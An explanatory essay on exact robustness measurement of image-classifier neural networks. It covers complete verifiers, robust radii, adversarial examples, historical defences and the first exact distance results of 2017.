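# What exact robustness measurements revealed about trained neural networks

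## What an exact robustness number measures

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. It might identify a handwritten digit, or tell whether a photograph shows a truck or a frog. Most classifiers today are neural networks. A network can classify nearly every picture in a test correctly, then get one of those same pictures wrong after a change so small that a person would hardly see it. Researchers call the changed picture an *adversarial example*, and have known since 2013 that such pictures exist. It is harder to determine how close the nearest one is, because finding one adversarial example doesn't rule out a closer one.

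A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, either finds an adversarial example within a set distance of the original picture or proves that none exists. Since 2017, researchers have run these programs on trained networks, nearly always small image classifiers. They get distances for single pictures and error rates for whole test sets, and both take some care to interpret.

### Scores and distances

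A picture reaches the network as a list of numbers, one per pixel, or three per pixel if it is in colour. Pictures in MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits that turns up in most of this work, have 28 × 28 grey pixels and so 784 numbers. A layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights that training has settled, adds up the products, and feeds the sums to simple units. The usual unit is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which lets a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

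ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

The results go on to the next layer. The last layer gives one score per class, called a *logit*, and the network predicts the class with the highest. The *logit margin* is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, so a positive margin means a right answer and a negative margin a wrong one. (A further formula turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of the predicted class is the network's *confidence*, which is not the same thing as robustness.)

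The literature measures the size of a change to an image in three ways. L1 distance is the sum of the changes to all the pixels, L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two images, and L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel. These measures can disagree about which of two changes is larger. Suppose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and all 784 pixels of a digit shift by 0.04. The L-infinity distance is 0.04, the L2 distance is 1.12 and the L1 distance is about 31. Turning one black pixel white instead gives a distance of 1 on all three measures. That is 25 times larger than the first change under L-infinity, but about 31 times smaller under L1. Most verification work uses L-infinity, so an image it reports as robust may still be easy to get misclassified by changing one pixel.

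The largest change that a test allows is called *epsilon*. Ordinary image files store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so multiplying epsilon by 255 converts it to grey levels. An epsilon of 0.04 is about 10 levels, and 0.1 is about 25. Some authors write epsilon as a fraction, such as 2/255 or 8/255, where the numerator is the number of grey levels. Verifiers normally let a pixel take any value between 0 and 1, including values between two grey levels, but two different image files must differ by at least one whole level, or about 0.004, in some pixel. An adversarial example at a distance below 0.004 therefore exists for the network as a mathematical function, but no ordinary image file can store it.

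### The robust radius and the adversarial error

The *robust radius* of a picture is the distance from it to its nearest adversarial example. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write this as an optimisation problem. Call the original picture x and a changed picture x′. Then:

- minimise the distance from x to x′,
- subject to the network giving x′ some class other than the correct one,
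- and to every pixel of x′ staying between 0 and 1.

If the network already misclassifies x, then x itself meets the conditions and the radius is zero. Strictly speaking, the radius is a limit, because the logits of two classes tie exactly on the boundary between them and misclassification begins just beyond it.

This version of the problem is untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counts. A *targeted* version requires a particular wrong class, such as when we measure how far a picture of a 1 must move before the network classifies it as a 3. The untargeted radius is the smallest of the targeted radii, so for ten digits it takes nine targeted searches to be sure of it. Searching towards only one class can give a radius that is too large. To save time, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, searched only towards the class with the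 second-highest score, which is a sensible guess about where the nearest adversarial example lies but may be wrong.

The other common number starts from a fixed epsilon. The *adversarial error* is the share of test pictures that the network either gets wrong already or can get wrong after some change within epsilon. Put in terms of radii:

adversarial error at epsilon = (number of test pictures with radius ≤ epsilon) ÷ (number of test pictures)

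Once the verifier has found each picture's radius, we can calculate the adversarial error at every epsilon without running it again. Suppose a test set has ten pictures. The network misclassifies one even without a perturbation, and the other nine have radii of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.12. At epsilon 0, the adversarial error is the ordinary error, 10%. It rises to 50% at 0.03 and 90% at 0.1.

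The adversarial error at a single epsilon doesn't determine each picture's robustness radius. If the error is 50% at 0.03, the remaining pictures might first fail at 0.031 or at 0.3. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues criticize reporting a single epsilon for this reason, and also because somebody has to choose the epsilon in advance, often without good grounds. But a single epsilon takes less computation. One yes-or-no question per picture settles the adversarial error, while Bosman and colleagues needed about twelve per picture to pin down a radius.

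*Robust accuracy* is 100% minus the adversarial error, so it is 50% in the example at epsilon 0.03. Some studies leave out the pictures that the network got wrong at the start. Five of the remaining nine survive, so the same network scores 56%. *Certified accuracy* counts only pictures that a verifier has proved robust. If the verifier runs out of time on one of the five survivors, certified accuracy over all ten pictures drops to 40%, even though the network is no less robust.

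### Closing in from both sides

An attack is a program that searches for adversarial examples. When it finds one, the distance to that example is an upper bound on the radius, because the nearest adversarial example is at least that close. When it fails, it gives no bound. Bastani and colleagues encountered this problem when they retrained an MNIST network on adversarial examples from an older attack. The network became more robust as measured by that attack, but not as measured by their own search.

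Lower bounds come from proofs. An *incomplete* verifier computes a region that contains every output the network can produce within epsilon, and usually many outputs it can't. If the region contains no wrong answer, the picture is robust. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce that answer within epsilon. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, describes attacks as overestimating robustness and proofs as underestimating it. A complete verifier finds the exact value, where the upper and lower bounds meet.

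A complete verifier splits the problem into cases. For any given input, each ReLU is either on (passing its number through) or off (giving zero). Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear formula, whose worst value within epsilon is easy to compute. The verifier doesn't need to split on units that can't change state within epsilon, and it can drop a whole branch of cases as soon as a quickly computed bound shows that the margin stays positive throughout. Every undecided unit can still double the number of cases, and Li and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take very long in the worst case. Each result holds for only one epsilon. To find the radius, the researcher bisects, trying a larger epsilon if the input is robust and a smaller one if it isn't, and halving the gap each time. Reluplex, which produced the first exact distances in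 2017, splits cases in this way. So does the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, which can also minimise the distance directly.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, two ReLUs and two classes, and suppose its logit margin is

margin = 1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

The input is (0, 0), where both ReLUs output zero and the margin is 1, so the network classifies it correctly. (Inputs here may be negative, unlike pixels.) How far away is the nearest adversarial example in L-infinity distance?

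An attack at (0.6, 0.6) gives an upper bound on the radius. The first ReLU gives 1.2 there and the second gives 0, so the margin is −0.2 and the network is wrong. Neither input has moved by more than 0.6, so the radius is at most 0.6.

A quick proof gives a lower bound on the radius. If each input moves by at most epsilon, then x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are each at most 2 × epsilon. Each ReLU can therefore subtract at most 2 × epsilon, so the two together subtract at most 4 × epsilon, and the margin can't fall below 1 − 4 × epsilon. This is positive for every epsilon below 0.25, so the radius is at least 0.25, and its exact value is between 0.25 and 0.6.

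The cheap proof is loose because it bounds each ReLU separately. The first is at its largest when x1 and x2 both go up, the second when x1 goes up and x2 goes *down*, and no single input does both. Going through the cases removes the slack:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Margin | Lowest value within epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 1 | 1 |
| on | off | 1 − (x1 + x2) | 1 − 2 × epsilon |
| off | on | 1 − (x1 − x2) | 1 − 2 × epsilon |
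| on | on | 1 − 2 × x1 | 1 − 2 × epsilon |

In the last row x2 cancels out, which the separate bounds couldn't account for. The worst margin over all cases is 1 − 2 × epsilon, which reaches zero at epsilon = 0.5, so the exact radius is 0.5. The attack's upper bound was 20% too high and the quick proof's lower bound was half the exact radius, though both bounds were valid.

The input (0.5, 0) lies on the boundary and differs from (0, 0) in only one coordinate, so it is 0.5 away in L1, L2 and L-infinity. No boundary point is closer in any of these norms, so all three radii are 0.5 in this example. The attack point (0.6, 0.6), however, is 0.6 away in L-infinity, 0.85 in L2 and 1.2 in L1.

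A verifier that answers only yes or no would approximate the exact value of 0.5 by bisection. Starting from the bracket 0.25 to 0.6, it proves robustness at 0.425, finds an adversarial example at 0.5125, and proves robustness again at about 0.469. These three queries narrow the bracket to between 0.469 and 0.5125. Bisection never reaches 0.5 exactly, but nine queries bring the width below 0.001.

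### What "exact" leaves open

Published radii are also known only to within an interval. Bosman and colleagues distinguish the *critical epsilon*, the largest change that provably does no harm, from the smallest change that does. In theory the two are almost equal. In practice they searched a grid with steps of 0.002, so an image whose true value is 0.0035 is recorded as 0.003, because the verifier proves robustness at 0.003 and finds an adversarial example at 0.005. That step, half a grey level, is fine enough for a radius of 0.1, but here the rounding understates the radius by 14%.

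Timeouts and memory failures also make the measurement less exact. In 61 of 2,301 cases (2.6%), all on small MNIST networks with an hour allowed per question, they left a wider gap than the grid did, and Bosman and colleagues recorded the lower end. More questions go unanswered on harder networks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe six image classifiers trained for provable robustness. α,β-CROWN, the winning verifier, had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about them and left 2,994 unanswered. The worst case was a wide network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 60.28%, and 14.33% of the questions timed out, so even with a complete verifier, its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%.

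Rounding is a different kind of problem, because the proofs are about real numbers while computers use floating point, which rounds after every step. Even the order of an addition can change the result, so two machines may compute slightly different logits from the same network and picture. The verifiers mostly use floating point too, and Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, note that both Reluplex and the mixed-integer verifier have occasionally given wrong results. A difference in the last decimal places should hardly matter when a picture's radius is far from the epsilon being tested, but it can change the verdict when the two are very close. Ladner and colleagues concede that in these close cases, no definition of a valid adversarial example is independent of the software that runs the network.

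Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, cite a benchmark on which 3% of the verdicts of "verification tools" were incorrect. The benchmark comes from *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight general-purpose checkers for C programs on 912 pieces of neural-network code. None of them is a verifier of the kind that produces robust radii, so the figure is almost no evidence about how far to trust a published radius. The 3% also understates how often the checkers' verdicts were wrong, because it includes runs that ended with no verdict. The checkers gave 225 wrong verdicts in 7,296 runs, but only 1,018 of those runs produced a definite verdict, so 22% of the definite verdicts were wrong. Nearly all of the wrong verdicts were false alarms.

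In the competition's main track in 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems and had one result that was either wrong or lacked the required counterexample. NeuralSAT solved 2,637 and had 94 such results, and nnenum solved 1,378 and had 58, so the choice of verifier matters a good deal. Even these counts may be too low, because the organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance, and a false proof of robustness stands unless a rival tool produces a genuine counterexample. An adversarial example is easy to check by running it through the network, but there is no such quick test yet for a proof of robustness. Ladner and colleagues say that a longer-term goal for the competition is proofs that a separate program could check.

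## What researchers believed about adversarial examples before 2017

Before 2017, researchers could find adversarial examples with attacks, but they had no exact measurements of the robust radius, the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the field, calls a 2017 method the first serious calculation of this distance. Earlier explanations of adversarial examples therefore relied on the ones that attacks happened to find. Some of these explanations imply something about the robust radius, so a verifier can check them. Others concern properties that the radius doesn't measure, such as how confident a network is when it's wrong.

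### Rare pockets

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the discovery of adversarial examples and offered the first explanation for them. The researchers looked for the smallest change to a picture, in L2 distance, that would make a network assign it to a chosen wrong class. They considered the exact minimum hard to compute, so they approximated it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser. They found a close adversarial example for every picture and network they tried. For a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, an average change of 0.058 per pixel (the root mean square over all 784) reduced accuracy on the training pictures to zero. Larger random changes, of 0.1 per pixel, caused no errors.

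Szegedy and colleagues therefore described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around a picture would rarely hit. As a possible explanation, they compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number although a random draw has no chance of picking one. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates the analogy with a classifier that is meant to recognise positive numbers but accepts the positive irrationals and the negative rationals. It classifies practically every randomly drawn number correctly, yet there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to each one it gets right. The same paper objects that nobody had explained why training would produce such a classifier.

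Taken literally, the analogy predicts a radius of zero for every picture. This can't be true of a ReLU network, because its logits change continuously with the pixels, so a picture with a positive margin keeps its class for at least some small distance. A looser claim could still be true, that adversarial examples lie near almost every picture but are rare among the points around it. Exact radii can test whether they are near, and finding large radii for many test pictures would refute that part of the claim. But a radius gives only the distance to the closest adversarial example, so it can't show how much of the space beyond that distance is adversarial.

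Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples *transfer*, meaning that an example made for one network often fools another. They trained two networks of the same shape on separate halves of the MNIST training set. Test pictures distorted just enough to fool the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the distortions to 0.1 per pixel, the rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size stayed at 2.7%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reported the same pattern, with transfer between two MNIST networks coming close to 100% once the first network's logit for the wrong class was about 20 above the next highest. A radius is measured on one network, so it can't show whether two networks share their adversarial examples. The nearest example is also the least likely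 to transfer, since it only just crosses the boundary.

### Too much linearity

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suspected that they were too nonlinear. Designers choose units such as the ReLU because nearly linear networks are easy to train, but the output of a linear function with many inputs can change a lot when each input changes only slightly. There was already a hint of this in the 2013 experiments, where a linear classifier with no hidden layers fell to zero accuracy at a distortion of 0.062 per pixel, about the same as the networks with hidden layers.

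For a linear classifier we can work out the L-infinity radius by hand. Each class has its own list of weights, and its logit is the weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Take the correct class and one wrong class, and let d be the difference between their weights, pixel by pixel. If pixel number i changes by some amount c_i, then

change in margin = d_1 × c_1 + d_2 × c_2 + … + d_n × c_n

No c_i may be larger than epsilon in either direction. The most damaging choice moves every pixel by the full epsilon, downwards where d_i is positive and upwards where it is negative. Each pixel then takes epsilon × |d_i| off the margin, so

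lowest margin within epsilon = margin − epsilon × (|d_1| + |d_2| + … + |d_n|)

The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the weight difference. The margin reaches zero when

radius = margin ÷ (L1 norm of the weight difference)

This is the targeted radius for one wrong class, and the nearest wrong class may not be the runner-up. A runner-up with a margin of 2 and a norm of 50 is 0.04 away, while a third class with a margin of 3 and a norm of 100 is 0.03 away. Pixels must also stay between 0 and 1, which rules out some perturbations, so the true radius is at least as large as the formula gives.

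Suppose a digit has a margin of 4 and all 784 weight differences are either 0.1 or −0.1. The norm is 78.4 and the radius is 0.051, or 13 grey levels. Changing one pixel by that amount takes about 0.005 off the margin, so changing all 784 takes off the full 4. Turning a single pixel from black to white moves the margin by 0.1, so an attacker who made changes of that size would need to alter 40 pixels.

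Random changes mostly cancel out. If every pixel moves by 0.051 in a random direction, the margin typically shifts by about 0.14, which is 28 times less than in the worst case. So even a plain linear classifier has nearby adversarial examples that are very hard to find by chance. The noise experiments of 2013 are therefore not evidence for the pocket explanation over the linear one.

The effect should grow with the size of the picture, because epsilon limits the change to each pixel separately, while the effects of those changes add up. With the same weights and margin, a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 numbers, would have a radius of 0.013, or about three grey levels. This comparison assumes that training on larger pictures leaves the weights and margins unchanged, which may not be true.

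Goodfellow and colleagues turned the idea into an attack, the *fast gradient sign method*. The gradient lists how steeply the network's loss (its training penalty for a wrong answer) rises with each pixel. In one step, the attack moves every pixel by epsilon in the direction that raises the loss. For a two-class linear classifier, this is the most damaging change of that size, ignoring the limits on pixel values. At epsilon 0.25 on MNIST, the attack caused a linear classifier to misclassify 99.9% of test pictures and a *maxout* network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, to misclassify 89.4%. They also tracked the logits as they moved a picture along the attack's direction and found a long, unbroken stretch of wrong answers, which they took as evidence that adversarial examples don't lie in fine pockets.

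An exact measurement can test this hypothesis fairly directly. If the network were linear, a picture's exact radius would equal its margin divided by the L1 norm of the margin's gradient, taking the smallest value over the wrong classes. A measured radius close to this prediction would support the linear account, while a large gap would show that the network is not close to linear over that distance. Carlini and Wagner offered some support in 2016, when they moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 test pictures to its adversarial example and found that the target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. But a correlation that high can hide a large change in slope. If the slope became ten times steeper halfway along, the correlation would still be 0.93, and extrapolating from the initial slope would put the boundary 5.5 times too far away.

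Goodfellow and colleagues also reported that networks make these mistakes with high confidence, 97.6% on average for the maxout network. A radius can't confirm or refute that. At the nearest adversarial example the two leading logits are practically tied, so neither class can have a probability much above 50%. High-confidence errors lie further out, and an epsilon of 0.25 is 64 grey levels. (Whether confidence on the *original* picture predicts its radius is a separate question, which researchers took up after 2020.)

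### Defences that stopped one attack

Researchers usually tested a defence by attacking the defended network and counting how often the attack failed. Goodfellow and colleagues, for instance, trained a maxout network on examples from their one-step attack, and its error on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But a failed attack gives no lower bound on the distance from a picture to its nearest adversarial example, so counting that picture as robust can overstate the network's robustness but not understate it.

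Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had reported 70% accuracy against the one-step attack at epsilon 0.7. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same flat grey, for which a network can give only one answer. This shows, without a verifier, that the network was not robust to every attack of that size.

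Defensive distillation was a subtler case. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, defined robustness as the average smallest change that causes a mistake, which is close to an average radius. They estimated it, however, with one attack, which changed pixels a few at a time and gave up after 112. Their defence divides the logits by a number T, the *temperature*, before turning them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme. It has three steps:

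- train a network at a high temperature,
- train a second network of the same shape, at the same temperature, to reproduce the first one's probabilities,
- set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Papernot and colleagues attacked 100 pictures, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes. At a distillation temperature of 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They acknowledged that other attacks might still work and left testing them to future work.

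Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that a network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. The average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. With two classes, a margin of 5 gives the wrong class a probability of 0.7%. A margin of 500 gives it a probability of about 10^−217, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient then becomes zero too, so the attack has no direction to follow. But multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change which one is highest, so on its own it leaves every radius unchanged.

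Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by 100 again, made two other small changes to the attack, and succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST attempts. Their stronger attacks, published a month later, succeeded every time. When these attacks targeted a random wrong class, the average L-infinity distance on MNIST was 0.16 for an ordinary network and 0.18 for a distilled one. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.013 for the ordinary network and 0.023 for the distilled one, a bigger difference than Carlini and Wagner's verdict of "almost no value" suggests. All four figures are upper bounds, so they can't show whether distillation raised the true radii a little or only made the search harder, but exact radii for both networks would.

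Defences proposed after distillation had the same problem. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on giving the attack misleading gradients. Researchers then began to check new defences for the paper's five warning signs, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that a defence can pass all five checks and still owe its apparent robustness to misleading gradients.

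### A search inside one linear region

Bastani and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't depend on the attack a defence had trained against. They wrote down the exact problem of finding the nearest point with a chosen wrong class, which has two cases for every ReLU, and judged it intractable. So they searched only the region where every ReLU stays on or off as it is at the original picture. The network is linear inside that region, so a standard linear program can find the nearest such point there in about 1.5 seconds on MNIST.

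The searched region may not contain an adversarial example. In the two-input network from the previous section, both ReLUs output zero at (0, 0). If the search keeps both off, the margin is 1 throughout the region, so the search finds nothing, although the exact radius is 0.5. When the search succeeds, its result is an upper bound on the radius, as with any other attack.

The new search gave a much tighter bound than L-BFGS did. On LeNet, a small MNIST network with 99.08% accuracy, L-BFGS found adversarial examples within 20 grey levels for 1.32% of test pictures, and the new search found them for 7.15%. Two rounds of retraining on L-BFGS examples lowered the L-BFGS rate to 0.99% but the new search's rate only to 6.97%. Retraining on examples from the new search lowered its own rate to 5.03%. The same objection applies to that improvement, because the same search supplied the training examples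 and tested the network, and the L-BFGS rate fell only slightly, to 1.12%. A 23-layer CIFAR-10 network was far more fragile. The new search found adversarial examples within 20 levels for 61.5% of pictures, at an average distance of 2.8 levels.

These results give the linearity hypothesis mixed support. The search found its adversarial examples without leaving the region where the network is exactly linear, which fits the hypothesis well. But at the same 20 levels, the one-step attack succeeded on only one of LeNet's 10,000 test pictures, while the search succeeded on about 715. Perhaps a full step of 20 levels moved most pictures out of the region where their gradient was valid.

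### The claim that gradients find nearly the worst case

Mądry and colleagues used an attack with smaller steps and more of them, called *projected gradient descent* (PGD). It starts from a random point within epsilon of the picture, then repeatedly moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss and brings any pixel that has changed by more than epsilon back within that limit. They used PGD for *adversarial training*, which trains the network on the attack's examples instead of the original pictures. Ideally, this minimises the worst loss within epsilon, averaged over the training set. If the worst loss is small enough for every picture, no adversarial example exists within epsilon of those pictures, but this guarantee holds only if PGD finds the worst case.

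Madry et al. argued that projected gradient descent (PGD) comes close to finding the highest loss an attack can reach. For a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points each. The runs ended in many different places, but the final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better than PGD. They added that isolated points with a much higher loss might still exist. Their experiment would probably have missed any point that PGD reaches from fewer than one in 100,000 starts, so it was still possible that some adversarial examples lay in small, rare pockets, as earlier work had suggested.

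Their MNIST network classified 98.8% of unchanged test pictures correctly. At epsilon 0.3, its accuracy was 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps and one start, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts. A stronger attack might find more mistakes, so 89.3% is an upper limit on robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, at epsilon 8/255, accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack and 45.8% against PGD, so a single linear step missed many adversarial examples even at that distance.

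This claim is about distance and error rates, unlike the claims about confidence and transfer, and a complete verifier can test it in two ways. It can search for adversarial examples for the pictures where PGD found none, or compare the distance to the adversarial example an attack finds with the exact distance to the nearest one. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) made the second comparison a few months later for a network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method.

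## The first exact distances to adversarial examples, 2017

Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill made that comparison. Carlini had co-designed the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the other three had helped build Reluplex, so together they could run a strong attack and a complete verifier on the same images. The network had to be tiny, with three hidden layers of 24 ReLUs, and it classified about 97% of MNIST digits correctly. They trained a second network by Mądry and colleagues' method to test whether adversarial training moves adversarial examples further away.

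The researchers took ten pictures and tried to measure the smallest change that would make a network assign each picture to each of the nine wrong classes, which gave 90 problems. They attempted these on two networks, in both L-infinity and L1 distance, for a total of 360.

### From an attack to an exact minimum

Each measurement started with the attack, which uses gradient descent to shrink the change to the picture while pushing the network towards the target class. The researchers then used Reluplex to run a binary search between zero and the distance of the example the attack found, stopping when the upper and lower limits were within 0.001 of each other, or a quarter of a grey level. From a typical starting distance of 0.042, that takes about six Reluplex queries.

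Reluplex splits a ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases only when it has to, but the measurements were still very slow. Tjeng and Tedrake (2017), in *Verifying Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, put the median at two to three days per distance, a figure they had from Katz. Many runs never finished:

| Training | Distance | Finished, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | L-infinity | 38 |
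| Conventional | L1 | 6 |
| Adversarial | L-infinity | 81 |
| Adversarial | L1 | 64 |

L1 was probably harder because it sums the absolute change in every pixel. The absolute value of a change c equals 2 × ReLU(c) − c, so encoding it this way can add up to 784 ReLUs to the network's own 72. Only six L1 cases finished on the conventional network, which is too few to compare the two kinds of training, and the researchers left L1 out of their comparison.

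### How small the distances were

In the 38 finished L-infinity cases on the conventional network, the nearest adversarial example of the target class was 0.038 away on average, or about ten grey levels. Each targeted distance is at least as large as the robust radius of its picture, so this figure is not an average robust radius. It also leaves out the 52 unfinished cases, whose distances may have been different.

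In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues computed a second set of exact distances by running Reluplex on two even smaller MNIST networks. One had two layers and the other three, with 20 units in each hidden layer. They used 100 correctly classified test pictures and targeted the class with the second-highest probability, a random wrong class and the least likely class. The table gives the average L-infinity distances, along with the best lower bound from an incomplete verifier and the distance found by the Carlini-Wagner attack.

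| Network | Target | Best lower bound | Exact distance | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | runner-up | 0.020 | 0.041 | 0.044 |
| Two layers | random | 0.032 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| Two layers | least likely | 0.046 | 0.117 | 0.122 |
| Three layers | runner-up | 0.017 | 0.042 | 0.048 |
| Three layers | random | 0.025 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| Three layers | least likely | 0.033 | 0.104 | 0.112 |

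Since a radius can't exceed the distance to the runner-up, the average radius on these networks was at most about 0.042, or 11 grey levels. The least likely class was 2.5 to 2.8 times as far away as the runner-up.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues tried every wrong class, so the average of a full set of 90 distances should have been around 0.07, comparable to the random-target rows. Their average was 0.038, which is closer to the runner-up rows. I think the simplest explanation is that Reluplex finished mostly the nearer targets, but the comparison is only suggestive because the networks and pictures were different.

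A larger epsilon lets more ReLUs change state, so the verifier has more cases to check. If that happened, 0.038 is too low as an average over all targets, though it may be fairly close to the average radius.

Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess had published some related figures in May 2017. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested single MNIST pictures at a few fixed distances, on a network with 100 hidden units. A picture of a 1 passed at 0.025 and failed at 0.05, while a 3 and an 8 passed at 0.05 and failed at 0.075. These brackets are of the same order as the later exact values, but they aren't brackets on the usual radius, because a picture failed only when at least *two* other classes caught up with the original one. (The paper defines distance as the L1 sum, but values this small look more like limits on each pixel.)

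Cheng and colleagues computed exact minima for other networks, but over all possible inputs instead of for one picture at a time. One network, with 27 inputs and 15 hidden units, controlled an agent in a simple game. Among all inputs for which it rated one particular action at least 1.1 times as probable as any other, the most fragile could tolerate a total change of just under 0.154. Raising the required ratio to 1.7 raised the minimum to 1.273. A minimum over all inputs is a stronger guarantee than a radius for one picture, but it may come from an input that would never occur in practice.

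The exact distances of Weng and colleagues also allow a rough check on the idea that networks are nearly linear. In a linear network, the distance to the boundary is the margin divided by a slope that is the same everywhere. CLEVER, an earlier method for estimating robustness, divides the margin by an estimate of the steepest slope near the picture, based on sampled points. On these two networks, its estimates averaged 53% to 57% of the exact distances. The steepest slope nearby was therefore roughly 1.8 times the average slope on the way to the nearest adversarial example, so the networks were not very close to linear over that distance. However, some of the gap may arise because most pixels in a picture of a digit are black and can only get brighter, which would push the nearest adversarial example further away even in a linear network.

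### The minima that gradient descent missed

The Carlini-Wagner attack did well on average. Carlini, Katz and colleagues report that its examples were often within 6.6% to 13% of the optimum across the two networks and both distance measures. The figure was about 12% for L-infinity on the conventional network.

The reported improvement of 12.3% is larger than the average distances suggest. In the 35 cases that finished on both networks, the average distance on the conventional network was 0.042 for the attack and 0.039 for the exact minimum, a difference of only 7%. Presumably the researchers averaged the percentage improvements from each case. If so, the attack must have done relatively worse in cases where the adversarial example was close, which are the cases that matter most for a picture's radius.

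In some cases, the closest adversarial example was 30% to 40% closer to the original picture than the one the attack found. Gradient descent follows the slope at its current position, so if the slope at the original picture leads towards a more distant part of the boundary, the attack settles on the nearest point it can reach there, and no small adjustment improves the result. When the researchers first moved the picture a small step towards the example that Reluplex had found, gradient descent went on to reach it, but they knew which way to move the picture only because Reluplex had already found that example.

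When the attack did badly on a picture for one target class, it often did badly on the same picture for many others. In an extreme case, a picture of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact minima were 21% to 47% better than the attack's results. For most targets, the first steps of gradient descent had led away from the nearest example. Trying all nine classes and keeping the closest result is therefore less likely to make up for a bad search towards any one of them.

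These misses don't directly refute Mądry and colleagues' claim about PGD, because PGD is a different attack and can restart from many random points. But later tests on whole MNIST test sets showed that PGD misses adversarial examples too.

Weng and colleagues' figures also indicate that the attack was good but imperfect. The average distance it found was 4% to 6% above the exact one on the two-layer network and 7% to 19% above it on the three-layer network. The exact distances were 2.1 to 3.2 times the lower bounds, so the attack gave the closer estimate, at least on networks this small.

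### Before and after adversarial training

Misleading gradients had made several earlier defences look stronger than they were. Such gradients can't inflate an exact distance, because the verifier doesn't rely on gradient descent to find the nearest adversarial example.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues compared the two networks on the 35 L-infinity cases that finished on both:

| Training | Attack, average | Exact minimum, average |
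|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.042 | 0.039 |
| Adversarial | 0.18 | 0.165 |

The average exact distance rose from 10 grey levels to 42, a factor of 4.2 or an increase of 323%. (The researchers also call it a 423% improvement, which would strictly mean a factor of 5.2.) To their knowledge, this was the first proof that a defence not designed to be provable had increased robustness.

Using the attack alone would have given almost the same factor, about 4.3. The attack's average gap to the optimum was similar on the two networks, at 12.3% and 11.2%. If adversarial training had worked by misleading gradient descent, the gap should have been much wider on the adversarially trained network. The researchers concluded that the defence hadn't overfitted to the kind of attack used in training.

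Yet in 7 of the 35 cases, the nearest adversarial example for the target class was closer after adversarial training, by 12.8% on average. For a case at the average distance, that is a decrease of 0.005, about five times the tolerance of the search, so it is unlikely to be due to rounding. If those seven cases began at about the average distance, the other 28 must have gained about 0.16 on average, so the overall average combines large gains with small losses.

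A picture's distance to one wrong class can shrink while its radius grows, if another class was nearer to begin with, so these seven losses don't mean that seven pictures became less robust. The 35 cases also aren't independent, because they come from at most ten pictures. There was only one network for each kind of training, so the experiment couldn't show how much individual distances differ between two conventionally trained networks with different random starting weights. It is hard to attribute a fourfold increase in the average to that kind of chance variation, but it might explain a 12.8% loss in a few cases.

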